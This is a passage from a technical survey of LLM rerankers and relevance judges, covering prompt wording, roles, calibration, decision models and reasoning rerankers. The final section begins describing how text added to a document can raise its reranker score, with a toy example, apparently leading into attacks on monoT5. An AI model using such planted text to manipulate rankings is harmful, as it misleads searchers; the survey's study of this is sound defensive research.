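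Twelve of the 15 winning prompts had a role, compared with half of the candidates, but this is only weak evidence that a role helps. If the winners were independent, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 2% of the time. They aren't independent, though, because the three winners without a role all came from Flan-T5-XXL. It is more realistic to count by model. The winning prompts had a role for four of the five models, and chance would produce four or more about 19% of the time. The evidence for putting the passage first is stronger, since the winning prompts did so for all five models on at least two of the three collections.

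The best-performing prompt is also a single extreme case, and any one of its parts might have had no effect or helped only in combination with another. A better way to test the effect of a role is to compare each prompt that includes one with the same prompt without it, then average the differences. The 768 prompts contain 384 such pairs for every model and collection.

In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) tested how five prompt features affect a model's relevance judgments. They switched the features on and off to make 32 templates and had a version of GPT-4 grade 3,000 query-document pairs with each. They measured the model's agreement with human assessors using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Asking the model to rate topicality and trustworthiness as well as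 overall relevance raised κ by 0.21 on average. Including a longer description of what the searcher wanted raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to simulate several judges lowered κ by 0.13, and giving it a role lowered κ by 0.04.

Roles may still help rerankers, since the model, the documents and the measure were all different here. A comparison that keeps all three the same is therefore worth making.

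The preference for putting the passage first may arise because a decoder-only model can then draw on the passage as it processes the query. Lin and colleagues tried a prompt that repeats the query after the passage for the same reason. This can't fully explain the 15 winners, though, because every token in Flan-T5's encoder can draw on every other regardless of order.

### Changes that leave the order alone

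A change of wording can alter every score without altering the ranking. A simple model makes the distinction clear. Let $m_{q,d}$ be the margin of document $d$ for query $q$ under one template, and $m'_{q,d}$ its margin under another:

$$m'_{q,d} = a\,m_{q,d} + b_q + e_{q,d}$$

The term $b_q$ raises or lowers the scores of all documents for a query by the same amount. It doesn't affect the ranking, because the software sorts each query's documents separately. The factor $a$ stretches or compresses the differences between document scores, which preserves the order if $a$ is positive and reverses it if $a$ is negative. The last term, $e_{q,d}$, is the change specific to one document, and when $a$ is positive, only this term can change the order.

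With graded labels, a prompt change that shifts the odds equally for every document can still change the ranking. Documents A and B in the earlier example had expected grades of 1.50 and 1.35. Suppose a more lenient wording doubles the odds of each grade relative to the one below it, for both documents. A's probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 become proportional to 0.05, 0.80 and 2.20, and B's 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 become proportional to 0.30, 0.10 and 2.60. The expected grades become 1.70 for A and 1.77 for B, so B now ranks above A.

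Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, measured both kinds of change. They placed the grading instructions of UMBRELA, an open reproduction of the relevance judge used at Bing, inside requests at five levels of politeness, from rude to extremely deferential, with three paraphrases per level. Eight models graded passages from a set of 3,498 query-passage pairs from TREC 2019 and 2020, though the three most expensive graded only a 40% sample.

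Tone had a clear, structured effect on only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With the neutral wording, its grades averaged 0.54 higher than the human ones. The model graded more strictly when the request was either rude or very deferential, and κ rose from 0.430 to about 0.484 in both cases. Zhang and Li suggest that agreement rose because the model's average grade moved closer to that of the human assessors, not because it judged any better. With stricter or more lenient assessors, the same change in tone could have lowered agreement.

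To test this explanation on the seven models that don't reason at length before answering, they split the queries into two halves. They measured how the average grade moved on one half and how agreement with human grades (κ) changed on the other, then swapped the halves. Agreement tended to rise when the average grade moved closer to the human average, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the change in the gap between these averages and the change in κ (p = 0.019). The rude requests also discouraged explanations, so their effect may not be due to tone alone.

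Changing the tone barely affected ranking quality: across 32 comparisons with the neutral tone, the largest average change in nDCG@10 was 0.011. But the order of the documents did change. Average Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, ranged from 0.743 to 0.947. Without ties, 0.743 would mean that about 13% of document pairs had swapped places. nDCG@10 does not reflect movement below the top ten or swaps between passages with the same human grade.

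A deferential wording reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's κ from 0.45 to 0.27, while two other wordings that a classifier rated as equally polite did not. This suggests that testing each tone with a single sentence may give misleading results.

### Wording a role

Sun and colleagues tried only one wording of the role. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, varied an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb in a sentence that introduces the model as a search assistant. Combining ten positive adjectives, such as "reliable", three modal verbs and ten positive adverbs, such as "accurately", gave 300 positive roles. Negative adjectives and adverbs, such as "clumsy" and "wrongly", gave another 300.

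With Llama 3.1 8B, the negative roles produced nDCG@10 scores from 0.094 to 0.555 on the TREC 2019 queries. The lowest score is so far below BM25's 0.506 that the model probably reversed some of its answers and put relevant passages last, which corresponds to a negative $a$ in the equation above. An operator is unlikely to describe a reranker as hopeless, so the range is better evidence of how the model responds to a bad description than of how it responds to harmless rewording. The positive roles gave more consistent results. In pointwise ranking, they also scored above the prompt without a role and the negative roles scored below it, but in pairwise ranking the two groups overlapped.

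Wang and colleagues used activation patching to locate the role's effect inside the model. They ran the model with a positive role and stored its internal values, then ran it with a negative role and replaced some of the values with the stored ones. If the margin moves back towards its value under the positive role, the replaced values carry information about the role. Replacing values had an effect at the role's own words in the early layers and at the final token in the later layers, but almost none at the query or the document. Of the three words, the adverb mattered most and the modal verb least.

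This suggests that the role mainly affects how the model turns its reading of a document into an answer, and has little effect on the reading itself. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B showed much the same pattern.

An ordinary positive role helps some models more than others. *RankSteer* (Wang, Chen and Verberne, 2026) reports results for yes/no scoring with and without a role, as baselines for another method. On the TREC 2020 queries, the role changed nDCG@10 from 0.611 to 0.623 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.490 to 0.508 for Mistral 7B and from 0.620 to 0.616 for Qwen2.5 7B. On eight BEIR datasets, the average gains were 0.041, 0.008 and 0.010 respectively. These changes are much smaller than the range across all the prompts in the 2024 experiments.

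### Ranking information that the answer leaves out

If wording can change a ranking this much while the model stays the same, a bad ranking doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the relevant documents. Some of what it computed may never reach the score. The margin is

$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})$$

where $h$ is the model's final internal vector, with thousands of components, and the two $w$ vectors are the fixed weights for the label tokens. The dot product measures $h$ along a single direction. Any difference between two documents at right angles to that direction has no effect on their scores.

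RankSteer attempts to recover some of this information without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Wang, Chen and Verberne chose five queries from TREC 2019, with ten relevant and ten irrelevant passages for each, and averaged the difference between the internal vectors of the two groups. The resulting relevance direction was nearly at right angles to the yes/no direction, with an average cosine between 0.03 and 0.12. They removed the small part that overlapped and called the rest the evidence direction, $v_{\text{evid}}$. While the model scores a passage, the software adjusts the vector at the last token in every layer:

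$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v_{\text{dec}})\,v_{\text{dec}} - \beta\,(h \cdot v_{\text{evid}})\,v_{\text{evid}}$$

Here $v_{\text{dec}}$ is the yes/no direction, scaled to length 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the adjustment changes each component, and the researchers tuned them on the remaining 38 queries. Another adjustment uses a direction taken from pairs of positive and negative roles.

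The full method, applied to the yes/no prompt with a role, raised nDCG@10 on the 2020 queries from 0.623 to 0.646 for Llama, from 0.508 to 0.636 for Mistral and from 0.616 to 0.659 for Qwen. The average over eight BEIR datasets also rose for all three models, though only from 0.454 to 0.459 for Llama, and scores on some datasets fell. Directions learned from web passages seem to transfer unevenly to other subjects.

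The gains depend on which directions are adjusted. In a separate test on 38 queries, adjusting the learned directions raised the score by 0.013, while adjusting random ones changed it by −0.001. It is less certain that unread evidence explains most of the improvement. In one test with Llama, adjusting only the evidence direction raised nDCG@10 from 0.680 to 0.684, adjusting only the yes/no direction raised it to 0.696, and adjusting both raised it to 0.706. Rescaling the yes/no direction just before the answer would do little more than change $a$ in the earlier equation, but the adjustment can change the order because it starts in earlier layers and later layers process the result. The right angle between the two directions is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since later layers can move information into the yes/no direction.

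Unlike improving the prompt's wording, the method requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial services don't normally provide.

### Prompt sensitivity of relevance judges

Relevance judges have been tested on a wider variety of prompts, including some that experts wrote independently. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people and 15 language models to each write a yes/no, a graded and a pairwise prompt. All the people had published at an information retrieval conference. Arabzadeh and Clarke discarded unusable prompts and ran the remaining 72 on GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, with passages from TREC 2020 and 2021.

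Expertise did not guarantee a good prompt. When GPT-4o gave yes/no judgements, prompts written by people had an average κ of 0.270, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Prompts written by language models averaged 0.434, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. No prompt was the best with all three judges, though UMBRELA's graded prompt did well with each.

In Arabzadeh and Clarke's averages, the variance was at most 0.005 for graded prompts, against 0.041 to 0.098 for yes/no prompts written by people. These figures don't support their description of graded judgements as the most sensitive to wording. The variance for graded prompts was low partly because the two smaller models barely agreed with the human grades (average κ between 0.004 and 0.102), so a bad prompt could not reduce agreement much.

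Even paraphrases of a good prompt can perform very differently. Thomas and colleagues wrote 42 paraphrases of their best template, and κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. For comparison, κ between two groups of trained human assessors in another test was 0.52. The researchers saw no obvious reason why some paraphrases did better than others.

A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so not all disagreement between two wordings comes from the change in wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this noise by giving 25 judges each prompt twice as well as a reworded version. When the task was to choose the more relevant of two passages, rewording reduced agreement by 0.034 more than repetition did, or about one extra changed verdict in 29. This was the smallest loss among the four tasks, and the largest was 0.181, for rating the coherence of a summary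 from 1 to 5. Choosing between two passages is easier to do consistently than grading one alone, so 0.034 may underestimate the effect of rewording on pointwise judges.

In many evaluations, the judge mainly needs to rank search systems correctly, since errors on individual documents can cancel out. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) added a role to UMBRELA's prompt and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking based on human grades. Their judges read short summaries of the documents. Some roles suited the query and others were deliberately out of place, such as a nightclub designer assessing documents about school testing.

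On the TREC 2020 systems, changing the role in the prompt hardly affected Llama 3.1 70B. Kendall's τ was 0.932 with the standard prompt and between 0.911 and 0.946 with the different roles. For Llama 3.1 8B, τ fell from 0.902 to 0.627 when its role was an assessor who puts factual support first. That role seems sensible, so an operator could easily adopt it without suspecting a problem.

### Choosing a template

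The safest approach is to test several wordings on queries with human grades, then measure the chosen one on queries that were not used to choose it. The second measurement matters because the top score among many wordings is usually partly due to luck.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether such a choice carries over to other documents by randomly splitting their 3,000 documents in half 1,000 times. The template that did best on one half beat the plainest template on the other half every time, and the best paraphrase beat the original wording 989 times. This is reassuring, but they did not split by query, so a query could have documents in both halves. Splitting by query would be a harder test and closer to real use, where most queries are new.

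The candidates should include two or three paraphrases of each design, and some pairs that differ in only one part, so that the operator can tell which part changed the results. Running one template twice gives a baseline for noise. The tests can be expensive, because ten templates with 50 queries and 100 documents per query take 50,000 calls. They also need to be repeated when the model changes, since neither Sun and colleagues nor Arabzadeh and Clarke found a wording that was best for every model.

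The measure of a prompt change should match how the model is used. For a reranker, nDCG@10 is the main measure, and Kendall's τ between templates shows how far individual documents move. For a relevance judge, the average grade and agreement with human assessors also matter, because a prompt change can shift every grade without changing the ranking.

A published result is more useful if it gives the lowest, median and highest scores across all the wordings tried, as well as the score of the chosen one. For Llama 3 on the 2019 queries, a reader who sees only 0.533 would expect much better results than one who also sees that four existing prompts scored 0.376 to 0.481 and that 0.533 came from the best of 768. Comparisons between ranking methods are fairer when the same number of wordings is tried for each. None of the experiments on wording described here included documents written to influence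 the score, so an operator who expects such documents should add some to the held-out set.

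## Rerankers trained on a fixed prompt, with and without written reasoning

The operator of a zero-shot reranker can try many prompt wordings and keep the best, but a trained reranker comes with its wording already chosen because its developers fine-tuned the model on many examples that all used one template. After that training, the template works less as an instruction in English and more as a cue the model has learned to respond to.

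### monoT5

The approach goes back to monoT5, introduced in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2020). The paper trained T5 to output "true" or "false" after an input of the form "Query: [query] Document: [document] Relevant:". This template contains no question or list of permitted answers. The model learned the task from MS MARCO, which supplies about 500,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage, along with irrelevant passages. Each training batch contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant examples.

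Reranking BM25's results with the 3-billion-parameter model raised MRR@10 on the MS MARCO development queries from 0.184 to 0.382. (MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, counting 0 if the top ten contain none.) A BERT reranker in the same pipeline reached 0.372. MonoT5 also improved the ranking of news articles in Robust04, which it was not trained on, raising nDCG over the first 20 results from 0.424 to 0.596.

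The score is the softmax over the two label tokens described earlier. Nogueira and colleagues also tried ranking by the logit of "true" alone and by its probability among all tokens, and both gave results close to zero. They don't explain the second failure, which is odd because a model trained to answer only "true" or "false" should give almost no probability to other tokens.

They then retrained a small T5 with other label words. The table gives MRR@10 by the number of training examples:

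| Label for relevant / irrelevant | 2,000 examples | 20,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.238 | 0.261 | 0.355 |
| false / true | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.340 |
| hot / cold | 0.205 | 0.216 | 0.353 |
| apple / orange | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.358 |
| hot / orange | 0.202 | 0.212 | 0.351 |
| Two word fragments | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.348 |

Labels with a suitable ordinary meaning help when training data is scarce, but with all the data, "apple" works as well as "true", and even labelling relevant documents "false" lowers performance by only 0.015. A label in a trained reranker therefore means whatever it was trained to mean. Reading the reversed model's scores in the usual way would reverse its ranking.

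### Qwen3-Reranker and the instruction field

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Qwen3-Reranker, a decoder-only successor with a longer template, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the template for a related reranker that also accepts images and video. The system message tells the model to judge whether the document meets the requirements set by the query and the instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The user's message has labelled fields for the instruction, the query and the document. The software reads the score from the first token of the model's answer.

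Training minimises $-\log p(l \mid q, d)$, where $l$ is "yes" for a relevant document and "no" for an irrelevant one. The supervised data consisted of about 7 million labelled and 12 million synthetic examples. Zhang and colleagues then merged several checkpoints from the training run into one model. The scoring formula printed in their paper has probabilities in the exponents where log-probabilities or logits belong, so implementing it literally would only produce scores between 0.27 and 0.73.

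Qwen3-Reranker's instruction field lets a user redefine relevance without retraining. This can be useful for collections such as ArguAna, part of BEIR, where the query is an argument and the relevant documents are counterarguments. A document that agrees with the query is on topic but not relevant. The user can explain this in the instruction field without changing the query, while monoT5's template has no place for it. A user could also ask for sources suitable for children or passages that state a date.

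Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model follows such instructions using FollowIR, a benchmark that changes the instruction for a query and checks whether the affected documents move in the right direction. A score of 0 means no net response, and 100 is the maximum. Three older rerankers scored between −1.64 and −0.01. Qwen3-Reranker scored 5.41, 14.84 and 8.05, from the smallest model to the largest. These scores are better but still far from reliable instruction following, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. Users should probably check with labelled examples that a new instruction changes the ranking as intended.

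### An open reranker from Project Greenhouse

Lin and colleagues wanted a reranker built entirely from public components, including its pre-training text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model from scratch in about 1,600 GPU-hours and turned it into a pointwise reranker called Gaggle. Its prompt template is nearly identical to monoT5's but uses "Passage:" instead of "Document:". The score is the margin between "true" and "false".

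Before fine-tuning, they discarded the model's output weights for every token except those two, so Gaggle cannot write text or answer with any other word.

Their training loss differs from that of Qwen3-Reranker, which looks at each document separately. Localised contrastive estimation compares one relevant document $d^+$ with $K$ irrelevant ones for the same query:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(q,d_i^-)}}$$

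The loss falls when the relevant document's score rises relative to the others. This comparison happens only in training, and the reranker still scores documents one at a time in use. With this loss, nDCG@10 averaged 0.641 over five years of TREC queries and 0.544 over seven BEIR collections, compared with 0.628 and 0.528 for a loss that treats each pair separately. The released model, which averages the weights of four training runs, scored 0.641 and 0.547. On the same candidates, monoT5 scored 0.604 and 0.520, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Reranker scored 0.605 and 0.541.

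In these experiments, the template the model trained on affected its scores less than the choice of training data did. Repeating the query after the passage, in both training and use, raised the averages from 0.641 to 0.647 and from 0.544 to 0.551, gains larger than the noise between runs. Lin and colleagues normally trained on about 250,000 queries from seven datasets, in which language models had found and relabeled relevant passages wrongly marked as irrelevant. Training on 400,000 examples from MS MARCO alone gave averages of 0.618 and 0.470.

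### Using a different template from the one in training

Rerankers are trained to give the right label only for inputs in the training format, so their scores may not keep their meaning when the format changes. The field names may differ, the query may come after the document, or the software may read the wrong label tokens. Gaggle's labels, for example, include the space before the word, and a tokenizer usually treats "true" with and without that space as different tokens.

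Developers evaluated each of these rerankers with the template it was trained on, so the published results give little evidence of how much a different template would affect ranking. The closest measurement involves a mismatch in how the model reads its input. Lin and colleagues trained a version of Gaggle in which each token could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. When they blocked the later tokens without retraining, average nDCG@10 on three collections fell from 0.753 to 0.700. The loss came from the mismatch between training and use, since the normal Gaggle, trained with later tokens blocked from the start, ranks as well as the unblocked version.

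A mismatched template may reduce performance by more or less than that. It is safest to copy the template exactly, including line breaks and length limits, and change only fields that varied during training, such as Qwen3-Reranker's instruction. A drawback of a fixed template is that everyone who downloads the model knows it, which matters for the attacks on monoT5 in the next section.

### What calibration adds to a ranking

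A reranker's score often looks like a probability. It is calibrated if it matches how often documents are relevant, so that 80% of the query-document pairs with a score of 0.8 are relevant.

Ranking doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose four documents have calibrated probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 2.2 to every margin changes the scores to 0.99, 0.93, 0.79 and 0.50. The order and nDCG@10 stay the same, but an operator who keeps every document scoring at least 0.5 would keep two before the shift and all four after it.

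Such cut-offs are common when search results go to another language model. Every passage uses tokens and irrelevant ones can distract the model, so the software needs a rule for how many to send. A fixed number doesn't account for the difference between queries with two good passages and queries with thirty.

The contrastive loss above gives no incentive for calibration, because adding the same constant to all of a query's scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and leaves the loss unchanged. A margin of 2 can therefore mean a good document for one query and a mediocre one for another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, measured this problem for a language model that scored documents by comparing them within each query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538, and it rose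 to 0.795 after they used the model's answers to five fixed yes/no questions about each document to put all queries on one scale.

Two measures of calibration recur in this work. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by size and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

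$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - r_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the bin's average prediction and $r_b$ is the share of its pairs that are relevant. Lower is better for both measures. A model that predicts the overall share of relevant pairs for every pair would have a perfect ECE but could not rank them, so ECE is only informative alongside a measure of ranking quality.

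### Decision models as rerankers

TypeSafe AI's Jev came out in September 2026 and was the first of the "decision models", also called System One models. Dinzinger and colleagues define a decision model as one that takes an input and one or more questions about it, and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. TypeSafe AI promises that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. For reranking, the question is whether a passage answers the query, and the software sorts passages by the probability of "yes".

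Earlier reports compared Jev with rerankers built on other, mostly smaller language models, which made it hard to tell whether its special training helped. Dinzinger and colleagues compared three versions of the same Qwen models: untuned, fine-tuned as decision models, and fine-tuned as rerankers. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over ten collections for the best available version of each kind. BM25 alone scored 0.432.

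| Underlying model | Untuned | Decision model | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.524 | 0.499 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.531 | 0.538 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.564 | 0.601 | 0.596 |

For models of up to 9 billion parameters, decision training adds almost nothing over prompting the untuned model, while reranker training adds between 0.06 and 0.30. Rerankers keep this advantage on collections that none of the fine-tuned models had trained on. At 27 billion parameters, the two kinds of training perform equally well, and the untuned model is close behind. Training on a fixed prompt therefore helps small models most, and an operator who can run a very large model loses little by keeping the freedom to change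 the prompt.

The result for the largest model is hard to interpret. Its best decision version comes from Kev, whose developer trained all the weights of a released chat model at this size but only small add-on weights for the smaller versions. Clef, another decision model built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, ranked slightly worse than the untuned model.

Decision models did better on calibration. On five years of TREC queries, with grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, Jev had an ECE of 0.075 and the largest Kev had 0.076. The 8-billion-parameter Kev had 0.113, compared with 0.257 for the Qwen3-Reranker of the same size. But this improvement didn't require special training. Dinzinger and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reranker with a contrastive loss plus an ordinary yes/no loss, and its ECE was 0.111, compared with 0.242 for a published reranker built on the same model.

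The advantage also depended on the wording of one sentence in the prompt. These results came from asking whether the passage answers the query. A looser question, which also counted passages with information that directly addresses the query, raised Jev's ECE from 0.075 to 0.224 and the 8-billion-parameter Kev's from 0.113 to 0.243. Average nDCG@10 for the fine-tuned decision models changed by at most 0.026 in either direction. The stricter question is closer to the TREC assessors' definition of relevance, so its probabilities fit their grades better. Dinzinger and colleagues add that rerankers cannot be adjusted this way because their training labels fix what counts as relevant. That seems too strong for Qwen3-Reranker, which has an instruction field for this purpose.

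Zhuang and colleagues, who repeated the graded-label experiments on newer models, found Jev less well calibrated. Only 66% of the TREC 2021 pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, and its ECE was 0.211. They asked for one of TREC's four grades and sent one passage at a time, whereas the ECE of 0.075 came from sending all 100 candidates together. When Dinzinger and colleagues also sent passages separately, Jev's ECE was 0.125 with the strict question and 0.260 with the looser one. Differences in set-up could therefore explain the disagreement. Calibration depends on the question and input format as well as the model, so an operator who changes either the question or the format has to check calibration again.

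### Correcting the scores and choosing a cut-off

Most of Jev's error was a matter of scale, and Zhuang and colleagues corrected much of it with Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,x + b)}}, \qquad x = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a yes/no score, $x$ is the margin, so $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift the margins as in the earlier model of prompt changes. The fitted $a$ is always positive, so the ranking stays the same. With $a$ and $b$ fitted on 2,257 human-graded pairs from 2019, Jev's Brier score on the 2021 queries fell from 0.213 to 0.147 and its ECE from 0.211 to 0.100. The correction also removed most of the effect of the question's wording. Six alternative questions gave Brier scores between 0.196 and 0.308 before the correction, and all six were at most 0.006 worse than the main question after it.

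A correction fitted on one kind of search may not suit another. Averaged over four BEIR collections, the values from 2019 made Jev's Brier score slightly worse (0.214 instead of 0.197). The failure was more serious when Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling for rerankers on MS MARCO queries, which have about one labelled relevant passage each. The corrected probabilities were far too low for TREC queries, which have many more, so a cut-off at 0.5 discarded nearly everything.

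Calibrated probabilities allow a cut-off that adapts to each query. The usual measure of a selected set is F1, which combines the share of selected documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that were selected. Zhuang and colleagues estimate F1 for the top $k$ documents from the probabilities and choose the $k$ with the highest estimate:

$$\widehat{F}(k) = \frac{2\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k)}{k + (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)}$$

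Here $n$ is the number of candidates, numbered from the highest probability to the lowest.

For the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.9, the estimates for keeping the top one, two, three and four documents are 0.62, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.64, so the rule keeps two. With the inflated scores of 0.99, 0.93, 0.79 and 0.50, it would keep all four.

On the 2021 queries, this rule gave corrected Jev an average F1 of 0.638. Always keeping the top ten gave 0.506, and a single threshold tuned on the 2019 queries gave 0.630. Choosing the best depth for each query from the human grades would have given 0.778. The rule is about as good as a tuned threshold, but an operator still has to collect labelled data for the correction.

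Good calibration can't make up for a poor ranking. When everything scoring above 0.5 was kept, a 4-billion-parameter reranker reached an F1 of 0.510. The decision model built on the same Qwen model was better calibrated but ranked less well, and it reached 0.426. At 27 billion parameters, the two ranked equally well, and the better calibrated decision model had the higher F1, 0.572 against 0.483.

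### Reasoning before the verdict

All the rerankers described so far answer immediately. A reasoning reranker first writes an analysis of the query and the document, then gives a label, and the software reads the score from that label's token. One might expect this to help, since written reasoning improves language models' answers to many difficult questions.

Rank1 (2025), by Weller and colleagues, applied the idea to pointwise reranking by training smaller models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues say this approach is attractive because people can read the reasons for each judgement, and the documents can still be processed in parallel because each has its own prompt. Reasoning also seemed promising for collections such as BRIGHT, where the link between query and document has to be inferred.

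Written reasoning requires considerable computation. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the Rank1 training data averages about 1,150 characters per document. At that length and four characters per token, reranking 100 candidates would require generating nearly 29,000 tokens, while direct scoring needs one prediction per document.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning is worth the extra computation. They trained seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on Rank1's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. Trained Qwen3-32B scored 0.737 on the TREC 2019 queries when it answered directly and 0.701 when it reasoned first. On BRIGHT it scored 0.246 directly and 0.230 with reasoning. Direct answers scored higher in 20 of the 21 comparisons (seven models on three collections). The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, which scored 0.226 with reasoning and 0.221 without.

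The gap's direction is stable, but its size varies a lot, although they call the gap stable. For the Qwen3 models on the 2019 queries, it was 0.113 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.048 at 8 billion, 0.031 at 14 billion and 0.036 at 32 billion. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts with longer ones from Gemini 3 Pro didn't close the gap. Human annotators preferred the Gemini texts in 70% of 200 cases, but the rankings were usually worse.

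Lin and colleagues cite a comparison by other researchers in which the model trained without reasoning also scored higher. Rank0, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Rank1's data without the reasoning, averaged 0.619 over five years of TREC queries, compared with 0.562 for Rank1 at the same size.

### Three attempts to close the gap

Earlier work had blamed the gap on wrong verdicts, on scores pushed towards 0 and 1, and on poor calibration. Chen and colleagues designed a repair for each:

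- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised writing its reasoning and verdict, and earned 80% of the reward for a correct verdict and the rest for correct formatting.
- **Grades.** The model gave both a true/false answer and a grade, the combination described earlier for rerankers that answer directly.
- **A separate scorer.** One model wrote the reasoning. A second model, trained further from the first, read it along with the query and document and produced only the label.

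The table gives nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 queries. The two versions with grades learned from Gemini's data and the others from DeepSeek-R1's.

| Qwen3 version | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.699 |
| Reasoning | 0.601 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 0.679 | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| Reasoning, with a separate scorer | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.690 |
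| Direct, with grades | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Reasoning, with grades | 0.659 | 0.689 | 0.707 |

Each repair helped, but none made reasoning better than direct scoring. Reinforcement learning came closest, raising the share of correct verdicts to that of direct scoring in eight of nine tests, but the rankings were still worse in all nine, by 0.003 to 0.037. The smallest gap is probably an underestimate, because the direct 14-billion-parameter model's 0.699 came from an unlucky run; its average over three seeds was higher.

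The result makes sense because a verdict depends only on whether a document's margin is above or below zero, while a ranking depends on how that margin compares with those of other documents. For example, a query may be about the share of disability claims approved after a hearing, while a passage gives the share approved on first application. A model that has just written that the passage covers the wrong stage will answer "false" with near certainty, as it will for a passage about cooking. A model that answers directly may give the first passage a somewhat higher score, correctly ranking it above the cooking passage.

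Chen and colleagues looked for this loss within a single output. They trained Qwen3-8B to write its label, then its reasoning, then the label again. The two labels were the same, but ranking by the label probabilities before the reasoning scored 0.727 on the 2019 queries, while ranking by those after it scored 0.682. On BRIGHT, the scores were 0.220 before and 0.195 after. They conclude that fine distinctions in the model's internal state get lost when it has to express them in words.

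The probe is weaker evidence than it looks because the first label is already in the model's text when it reaches the second, so the model can copy that label with high confidence. Copying alone could push the scores to the extremes, whatever the reasoning contained. The bottleneck argument is also incomplete, since the final label token can draw directly on the query and the document as well as the written reasoning. The main comparisons remain good evidence that reasoning hurts pointwise ranking with current training methods, but why it does so is less certain. Chen and colleagues also did not try some possible fixes, including losses that compare documents, which improved Gaggle.

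### Where reasoning helps

Some small models without ranking training did better with reasoning. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.111 to 0.153 on BRIGHT, and untrained Qwen3-8B from 0.459 to 0.503 on the TREC 2020 queries. Qwen3-0.6B couldn't follow the direct prompt at all, but scored 0.441 on the 2019 queries when it reasoned first. Untrained Qwen3-32B did worse with reasoning, scoring 0.585 compared with 0.677 for direct answers.

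These gains may reflect a poor direct prompt more than a benefit of reasoning. Dinzinger and colleagues used their own question and got 0.637 from untrained Qwen3-8B on the 2020 queries without reasoning, far above the 0.503 it reached with reasoning here. Their score for Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning on the 2019 queries was 0.433, about the same as its score with reasoning here, and both scores are below BM25's 0.506. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different candidates. Still, an operator whose small model gives poor direct scores should try another wording, or a reranker trained for the task, before generating 100 pieces of reasoning per query.

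Written reasoning can also give better results when training data is limited. After 10,000 examples, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was ahead on BRIGHT, but the direct version overtook it as the data grew. TFRank, another pointwise reranker that Chen and colleagues describe, learns from written reasoning during training but scores documents directly in use, so it doesn't have to generate reasoning for each one.

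## Documents that repeat words from the prompt

In a pointwise system, text added to a document can change only that document's margin. Suppose five documents have margins of 4.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and the author of the last one adds text that raises its margin by 3.2:

| Document | Margin before | Place before | Margin after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
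| C | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 4 |
| D | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| E | −1.0 | 5 | 2.2 | 3 |

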